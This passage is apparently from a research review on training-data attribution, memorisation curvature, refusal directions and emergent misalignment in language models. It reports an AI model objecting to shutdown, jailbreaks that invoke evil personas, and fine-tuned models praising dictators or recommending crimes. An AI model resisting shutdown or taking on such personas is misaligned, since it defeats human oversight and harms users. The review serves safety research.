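If only one example in a million constrains a direction, and that example's curvature there is 1, the average curvature is one millionth. Dividing by this eigenvalue multiplies the direction's contribution by a million. A large result is appropriate because no other example constrains the parameters along that direction, but it depends on a tiny number that researchers can only approximate. The table shows how an error of 0.0005 affects a well-constrained direction and a poorly constrained one.

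| Eigenvalue | Multiplier $1/\lambda$ | Multiplier if the estimate of λ is 0.0005 too low | Multiplier with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0005 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.9 |

The Hessian has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero, and it can have negative eigenvalues if the network has not reached a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. This stabilises the estimate, but the distortion it introduces falls almost entirely on rare cases. In the table, damping lowers the multiplier by 9% in the first direction and by about 99% in the second. Grosse and colleagues set their damping at a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer, which corresponds to the last column if the average is 1. An auditor who uses such estimates to find the few documents behind a rare behaviour, or a few poisoned examples behind a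 backdoor, may therefore greatly underestimate the influence of those examples.

### Are influence estimates reliable?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining, starting with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that also raises the Hessian's eigenvalues, the estimated and true rankings of influential examples had a correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with some damping. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On ImageNet, retraining was too noisy to be a good standard of comparison.

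Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that most of this mismatch comes from three differences between retraining and what the estimates describe. Retraining starts from new random weights and may end up at a quite different solution, whereas the formula describes small movements from the present one. Damping keeps the parameters closer still. If the original training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by training it for longer. Bae and colleagues define the proximal Bregman response as, roughly, what happens if the model unlearns one example while its parameters and its other predictions stay close to where they are. Influence estimates match this much better than they match retraining.

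This is a good defence of the method, but it limits what an auditor can conclude. The method does not show whether a model would still know something dangerous if it were retrained without a particular document.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian. For each query they scanned at least ten million training sequences, a fraction of the training data. Influence was concentrated in a small share of sequences, but not in single ones. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. No sequence had an influence of 1 in any of the eight queries they plotted, which would mean that adding a copy multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. As a check, they tried six famous passages that the model could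 recite, and the most influential sequences always contained the passage.

When an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential training sequences for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Word order also mattered a good deal. A made-up sentence naming a country's first president strongly influenced a query asking for that name when the name came at the end of the sentence, but had far less influence when it came at the start.

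Later evaluations were less favourable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence estimates performed poorly on most of their tasks. They suggest that changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues also report that the original form of the method performs poorly in practice.

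In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave more accurate influence scores in a controlled classification test. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts the outputs of retrained models almost perfectly when researchers drop 1% of the training data, while competing methods' predictions often correlate with the actual outputs at below 0.4. Its accuracy declines as they drop more, up to 20%, because the effect is no longer linear. It is also hard to use for many queries at once.

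Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects attribution methods. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right documents were in its top 50. TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Rare facts were thus easier to trace, although the researchers searched a small fine-tuning set rather than a pretraining corpus.

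Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is concentrated in a few tokens, but the usual methods average over all of them. The usual loss also gives those few tokens too little weight, because its gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, and a model is likely to be this confident about a fact it has memorised. On one dataset, the simplest gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Removing the factor raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

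Ordinary keyword search alone did well in most of these tests. It fails when the relevant text shares no words with the query, as with Hal, but an auditor looking for the source of a specific dangerous fact should probably try it first.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned. They removed every training sentence that used a certain grammatical construction or stated a certain fact, then trained a second model without them to confirm that those sentences had taught the first model the construction or fact. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact, and results varied with the setting. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a document, but retraining without the document is the stronger test. Retraining takes a lot of computation.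 *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its influence estimates this way.

### Separating memorised text by its curvature

The Hessian can also show which parts of a model store memorised text, without tracing the text to a document. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, so a small change to the weights makes the model forget it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. If 1,000 examples all use a direction, with a curvature of 1 for each, its average curvature is 1. If only one memorised example uses a direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the other 999, the average is only 0.1. Directions that look flat on average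 may therefore store memorised text.

The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and, for each weight matrix $W$ they studied, recorded how the incoming activations vary together and how the gradients on the output side do. These two tables have eigenvectors $v_j$ and $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. Any weight matrix is a sum of components built from them:

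$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The edit kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. It changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

The edit cut the share of memorised passages that the model could recite word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%. A competing method, which needs a list of memorised passages to learn what to remove, did about as well on passages like those in its list, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, based on the components' size rather than their curvature, did nearly as well on this model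 but clearly worse on the quotations in a smaller one.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds of facts. It changed by a few points at most on questions like who sings lead in a band, but fell by 78% of its original value on questions about companies' chief executives. The ranking by rarity is approximate because the researchers took it from an earlier model in the same family and based it on a proxy for frequency.

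The losses in mathematics were mostly in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic is a common skill, so low-curvature directions do not hold only rare knowledge. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums of this size, or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions. They add that some low-curvature directions could hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms.

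This is some of the clearest evidence for one version of the tail hypothesis, that parts of the model that matter little on average can be decisive for particular outputs. But curvature measures average effect, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether retraining the model produces the same components. Curvature also does not reliably identify single memorised items. In image generators, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature with respect to the input, a related measure, shows when a model starts to memorise but does not reflect how often it copies any one image.

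### Dangerous knowledge that is rare in the data

A specific step in making a weapon is a stored fact, and probably a rare one. If it is like the other rare facts in these experiments, it depends on a few documents and on directions hardly used for ordinary text. Keeping those documents out of the training data should then remove the fact and do little other harm to the model. The CIFAR-100 experiment supports this by analogy. When the high-influence images were removed, lost accuracy on all the other test images lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.16 points.

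*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies such a filter to language models and concludes that filtering the pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are public. It makes sense that a filter would withstand fine-tuning better than an edit made after training. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back. A model never trained on the documents has no memory of them to recover, so an attacker has to find the knowledge elsewhere and train the model on it.

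Studies of ordinary facts suggest that filtering training data works, but incompletely. In a review, Sindlinger and colleagues describe two retraining studies from 2026 in which removing or anonymising mentions of an entity suppressed the learning of facts about it. They also describe a 2025 study in which models recalled some facts even though no training text mentioned both of the things the fact connects. The study's explanation is that the models guessed common answers and drew on related facts. Filtering out a dangerous recipe would likewise be incomplete if the model could infer a missing step from harmless chemistry. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests a related risk, that models can combine rare things they have memorised separately.

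General skills are harder to filter out, because models can learn them from so much of the text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study that removed a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training text. The models still learned to handle it, with help from related constructions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* looked for the source of such help for 15 grammatical patterns. It kept the direct examples in the training data and removed some of the other sentences. Removing the most influential of these hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. However, a study that taught models invented words found no such learning from indirect evidence. If a model can reconstruct a point of grammar this way, it can presumably do the same for planning, persuasion or finding flaws in code, which appear in some form in a large share of text.

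Merullo and colleagues' edited model lost much of its memory for facts but could still answer questions using a text it was given. This suggests a further limit to filtering, because a filtered model could probably also follow a dangerous document that a user pastes into the conversation or that the model finds with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who cannot get the document themselves.

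A filter also offers little protection against a model's own bad conduct. A model disposed to mislead an overseer can do so with the skills it needs for ordinary work, without any secret information. No small set of documents contains that disposition the way a few pages can contain a recipe. Even where researchers trace a misalignment feature to particular web text, deleting the text may not remove the behaviour.

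## Refusal

A chat model may refuse a request because it is harmful, leaves out something the model needs, or asks for something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording. Refusal is common across many subjects, unlike reciting an obscure fact, so under the core hypothesis we would expect one strong signal behind all these refusals. The features for particular kinds of refusal could still be rare.

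Research in 2024 linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Adding this direction made models refuse even harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two revisions of that claim. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness in the tokens of the request and a separate one for refusal in the tokens just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

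### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in three open chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each kind, they took 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 that it should answer, and recorded the activation $h$ at a fixed token just before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

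$$r = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(\text{refuse}_i) - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} h(\text{answer}_i)$$

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranges from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions form two groups. Seven concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate speech or help with crimes. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, or that treat it as a person. The average similarity is 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between the groups. Only 14 of the 55 pairs reach 0.7, the threshold for a match in the GPT-2 experiment.

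Subject matter doesn't seem to explain this, since the prompts for every kind of refusal covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some directions, keeping the subject but changing the reason to refuse. When they turned harmful requests into ones beyond the model's abilities, the rebuilt direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had smaller effects of the expected kind, and two had none.

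However, the prompts came from four datasets that may differ in style as well as in the reason to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for style more carefully by using 213 sets of four prompts, each with a shared topic and form. Each set contains a prompt that asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a fictional person, a prompt that asks for something unsafe, and an answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The average between Joad and colleagues' two groups was only 0.42, so some of the variety among their eleven directions may come from the datasets.

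Son and colleagues split each direction into a part common to both kinds and a part specific to one. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, these parts have lengths

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}},$$

or 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39 in these models. The split follows directly from the cosine, so it adds no new evidence that the common part is large.

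Linear probes trained to recognise unsafe requests also recognised unanswerable ones 80% to 86% of the time, where chance is 50%, but probes trained on unanswerable requests recognised unsafe ones only 58% to 63% of the time. Signals specific to each kind of request appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later features specify the reason.

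*C-ΔΘ* (2026) measured how much refusal relies on the same channels across five categories of harm, without comparing directions or using SAEs. For each category, it selected the 20% of eligible channels in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to refusal. On average, the channels that two categories shared made up 57% of all the channels selected for either, so about 73% of one category's channels were also selected for the other, compared with 20% for random selections.

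### One effect, many styles

Joad and colleagues added each of the eleven directions to the models' activations while the models answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the models refused half of each kind. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 88% of each kind. The other two models behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 65% in Llama and left them at 50% in Qwen.

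The researchers describe steering as a single control knob that works much the same way whichever direction they use. But once a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rate can't distinguish between directions. The differences are much clearer at moderate strengths, as these rates of refusing harmless prompts in Gemma show:

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
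| Incomplete requests | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Treating the model as a person | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Help with crimes | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The exact levels are uncertain, because the paper gives a starting rate of 50% but reports rates of 20% to 29% at strength 10. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strengths and that the results are nearly identical only at high ones.

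The directions also affect how a model refuses. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, steering it with the direction for treating the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI and couldn't perform actions in the real world. Steering it with the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand. All of Gemma's refusals under the first direction cited its own limitations. Llama and Qwen, steered with their own versions of that direction, most often cited safety instead, so the link between direction and refusal style is weaker in those models.

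### How many features do the eleven kinds share?

Joad and colleagues looked for features shared by eleven kinds of refusal, using public SAEs with 16,384 features each for three layers of Gemma. For each kind, they scored every feature by how much more often it fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered, and kept the 1,000 highest scorers. They report that 878 features at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31 appear in all eleven lists. Two random lists of this length would share only about 61. Some of the remaining features relate to a style, such as a terse "I don't understand", or to a domain, such as legal disclaimers.

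The paper calls the features shared across kinds of refusal a core and the others a tail. The core features would not necessarily reappear in an SAE trained from another seed.

The reported counts also conflict with the paper's comparisons of pairs of lists. The number of features shared by all eleven lists can't exceed the number shared by any two, but the two least similar lists share only 787 features at layer 9, 767 at layer 20 and 731 at layer 31. If both analyses used the same lists, the reported counts are too high, though the overlap could still be large.

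It is also unclear how 1,000 features could distinguish refusals at a single token. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, lists a layer-20 SAE of this size that averages about 91 active features per token. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* collection, which contains these SAEs, has layer-9 versions that average between 14 and 186. Joad and colleagues don't say which versions they used.

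If 91 features are active on each prompt, the firing rates of all 16,384 features add up to 91, so the average firing rate of any 1,000 of them is at most 9%, or about 3 prompts in 32. A list's average score can't be higher than this either. The best features presumably score much higher, so many of the others must score close to zero.

This could inflate the overlap. If fewer than 1,000 features had positive scores, the list would have to include features that scored zero, most of which never fired on any of the prompts. A program that broke these ties by feature number would tend to put the same inactive features on every list. The paper says it selects only features with positive scores, which would rule this out. But then, for each kind of refusal, at least 1,000 features would have to fire more often on the refused prompts, even though so few are active at once.

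The overlaps also fail to follow the similarity of the directions, as these pairs at layer 20 show:

| Pair of refusal kinds | Cosine similarity of directions | Shared features out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (CoCoNot dataset) and help with crimes | 0.89 | 789 |
| Treating the model as a person and the over-refusal test | 0.24 | 936 |
| Incomplete requests and the over-refusal test | −0.06 | 849 |

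If the shared features produced the refusal directions, the most similar directions should share the most features. These pairs show the opposite, which suggests that most features on the lists have little to do with the directions. Ten of the eleven kinds also draw their harmless prompts from the same pool, which could add to the overlap. The paper doesn't report enough to show how much of the overlap comes from ties, so the size of the shared core is still unknown. Comparing only the ten or twenty highest-scoring features would be a better test.

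There is more direct evidence that some features are shared. Adding the average direction of the ten highest-scoring features for each kind made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of the harmful prompts, while random features had a much weaker effect. In the paper's examples, some features recur across the datasets, including those for harmful requests and disinformation, while others are specific to one kind, such as those for coercive messages or requests to transcribe audio.

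These labels are uncertain because a language model wrote them from the prompts in a given dataset that most strongly activated the feature. It labelled feature 7137 "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crimes, but gave it a label about translating attached media on prompts beyond the model's abilities. The feature might represent something more general that both sets of prompts share, or the labels might mostly reflect which prompts were available.

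*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives a clearer example of a specialised feature. Adding a feature for infectious disease made a model refuse and cite concerns about creating a dangerous pathogen.

Shared features are compatible with quite different directions. Suppose that two features point at right angles to each other, and that one kind of refusal uses them at strengths 3 and 1 while another uses them at strengths 1 and 3. The cosine similarity of the resulting directions is

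$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.6,$$

even though both use exactly the same features. Joad and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, as different combinations of shared features.

### Stability across prompts

The refusal direction changes little when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless ones that it answered. They recomputed it 100 times from 32 prompts of each type. The small-sample directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90. Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other.

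Such a direction could be much less reliable for a behaviour that an auditor has seen only three times, even if the model represents that behaviour just as clearly. If sampling noise is independent of the true direction, a similarity of 0.96 with 32 prompts per class means that the squared length of the noise is $1/0.96^2 - 1$, or about 8.5%, of the squared length of the true direction. This share is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with three per class it would be about 91%, and the expected similarity would fall to about 0.72.

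Changing the dataset affects the refusal direction more than drawing a new sample from the same dataset. When Joad and colleagues computed the reference direction from a separate set of prompts, its average similarity to the directions from the original pool was 0.70. Wu and colleagues' circuits for grammar also changed more with rewording than with a new sample.

The direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests was less stable than the main direction and nearly at right angles to it (similarity of about 0.10). The main direction may therefore partly represent whether a request is harmful, not only the decision to refuse.

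None of this measures stability across SAE seeds. Averaging activations doesn't involve an SAE, and Joad and colleagues used only one public SAE for each layer they studied. Their refusal direction could be very stable even if each new SAE split it between different features, as can happen with the unstable features in GPT-2.

An SAE's training text can also determine whether it represents refusal well. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on the Pile, a large general text collection, could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few features. One trained on chat conversations did much better, and its features were easier to interpret. The training text mattered more than the model version, since SAEs trained on a base model (one without chat training) with chat data did better than SAEs trained on the chat model with the Pile. Refusal can therefore look like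 part of the tail because the SAE was trained on too few conversations, just as specialised training text helped with rare physics terms.

### Features that accompany refusal without causing it

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of inventing an answer. Kazei did not test whether this kind of refusal uses the same direction as refusing harmful requests. Kazei did most of the detailed work on Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 147 of 784 questions and answered 402 wrongly.

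An SAE with 32,768 features split the refusal direction into several features for tone, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Feature 2191 promotes the word "As", which opens nearly all of this model's refusals, as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". It fired on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. Adding enough of its direction made a refusal opening the most likely first word in all 30 questions tested.

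The apology feature fired on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction at similar strengths never produced an apology. A feature can therefore fire on nearly every refusal without causing its wording, which is a problem for lists that rank features by how often they fire on refusals, such as Joad and colleagues'.

Kazei also found a refusal direction with a linear probe and another by directly optimising the first word. These two directions and that of feature 2191 were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but each could make most wrong answers open like refusals. None of them would match under the 45-degree limit used for SAE features. A test that compares only directions could therefore classify a refusal feature as unstable even if the next SAE had a feature with the same effect but a quite different direction.

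That effect was mostly limited to the first word. Only about a third of the altered answers became full refusals, and forcing the opening words without changing any activations gave about the same result. The SAE also captured only half of the variance in these activations and was trained on the base version of the model, so it may miss some relevant features.

### Dormant refusal features

Some refusal features are inactive in normal use. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that refusal depends on in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features they identified were inactive on prompts for which they seemed necessary, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. The researchers found that these features can become active when others are suppressed, and can then help to preserve the refusal.

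Many of the features have explanations about punctuation or programming, which don't suggest a connection with refusal. But when Prakash and colleagues activated the dormant features in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At higher strengths, it refused to answer. In Llama, the same test produced only fragments that repeatedly used "no".

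Suppressing features also puts a model into unusual states, so some of the activity that follows may be an artefact. Prakash and colleagues recommend repeating the work with several SAEs, since many features depend on the training seed. We don't yet know whether the dormant features would reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds.

Dormant features make it harder to test the tail hypothesis by removing unstable features. If refusal persisted after the removal, it may never have depended on the unstable features, or dormant features may have taken over. Measuring a dormant feature's average effect would not show which explanation is right, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Researchers would have to check which features become active after the removal and whether refusal then depends on them.

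## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to almost any question, not just whether it refuses particular requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

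The usual test asks a model eight open-ended questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misalignment depends a good deal on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

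When fine-tuning a model on code also changes its answers about politics, the training presumably works through something that many parts of the model use. The core hypothesis is therefore most likely to hold in this case.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this shared mechanism in GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect is not limited to code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers had the same effect.

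They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. To find the features behind the change in behaviour, they ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

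Wang and colleagues call the most effective of the ten features the toxic persona feature. It ranked tenth by its rise in activation. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. Adding the feature's direction makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

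In the study, the rise in the toxic persona feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The rise was also visible when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test, so the feature could be a useful early warning. However, Wang and colleagues say their audit was fairly easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and could produce it at will. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature came 58th, so an auditor using that list would have to examine dozens of candidates.

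Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features that protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation fell more than any other's. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing many of these protective features in the original model caused little misalignment. Testing a feature only by removing it from a well-behaved model can therefore miss that restoring it would repair a misaligned one.

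### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by learning to give bad advice either about medicine only or in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad answers in the training data, so fine-tuning amplifies that character, and the model also takes on its other habits.

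They tested part of this by adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. The model's loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss directly by activating the feature.

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A model can learn the narrow solution, but the general one has lower loss, resists perturbation better and has more influence on how the model handles pretraining text. All three differences favour the core hypothesis, since they fit a direction that the model already uses widely and that training can easily reach.

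Their argument builds on their earlier finding that different fine-tunes converge on one direction. They computed this direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding it to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and removing it from various misaligned models made them more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most cosine similarities between directions from different datasets were above 0.8.

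Nadaf found a similar convergence in the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning it separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice shifted its activations in nearly the same direction each time. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90 on Nadaf's index, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind.

Nadaf also looked for this structure in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many answers in four domains, including code, and kept the four main dimensions of the difference in each domain. The resulting subspaces overlapped across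 domains by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would overlap by less than 0.001.

Experiments with this subspace give some of the best evidence that it matters:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Removing the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removing a random subspace of the same size throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
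| Adding the subspace to the original model, at the highest strength within the planned range | 45.4% |

But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero. This may be because giving reckless advice in one domain is itself part of what the subspace represents, or because the removal leaves the model unable to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment went away, which suggests that a subspace can be essential for learning a behaviour but carry only part of it afterwards.

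Nadaf's curvature measurements support the same conclusion as Soligo and colleagues' comparison. The total curvature of the loss was about seven times as high along the weight directions shared by the three fine-tunes as along random directions. Merullo and colleagues found memorised text mainly in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, so broad misalignment seems to use a different part of the model than memorised text does. However, the two studies measured curvature differently, and Nadaf's result comes from a single model.

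### How much a single feature can do

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated OpenAI's search in four open models with public SAEs. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and made a comparison model by fine-tuning on good advice from the same domain. For each feature $i$, they calculated the shift

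$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{bad}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{good}},$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation on the 44 test prompts. Subtracting the good-advice model removes changes that come merely from training on medicine or law.

Only 7% to 27% of features shifted, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. Among the 200 features that rose the most, the majority had no obvious connection with misalignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. The researchers read the feature explanations and chose about 30 candidates per model, such as features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. They steered the good-advice models with each one. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned answers. The steering results include only steering strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

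| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62% comes from a Gemma 3 feature that activates on jailbreaks asking for an evil or uncensored assistant, and it resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Some of the other features were quite different. One of the strongest in Gemma 2 activates on grand, villainous declarations, and another activates on moralising about gender.

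To test whether steering with any feature would cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues tried 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in each model. For Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features' best rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, while the chosen features' averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. The chosen features' averages are low because four out of five candidates did not cause misalignment. The paper doesn't give these averages for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

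The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment the feature could cause. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five largest shifts in all three domains, but steering with it produced misaligned answers only 10% of the time. The jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 was the most powerful in the study, but it ranked between 87th and 120th by size of shift, so an auditor who examined only the ten largest shifts would have missed it.

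This result is less surprising given that the two numbers measure different things. The shift measures how far fine-tuning moved a feature, while steering measures how much misalignment the feature can cause when pushed nearly to the point where the model stops working properly. A feature's contribution to misalignment depends on both. Subtracting the feature from a misaligned model comes closer to measuring that contribution, and the results vary. Subtracting the feature for villainous declarations brought Gemma 2's misalignment to 1% or less in all three domains. In Qwen, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 25% to 4% in the medical model but only from 21% to 18% in the legal one.

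### From the features back to web text

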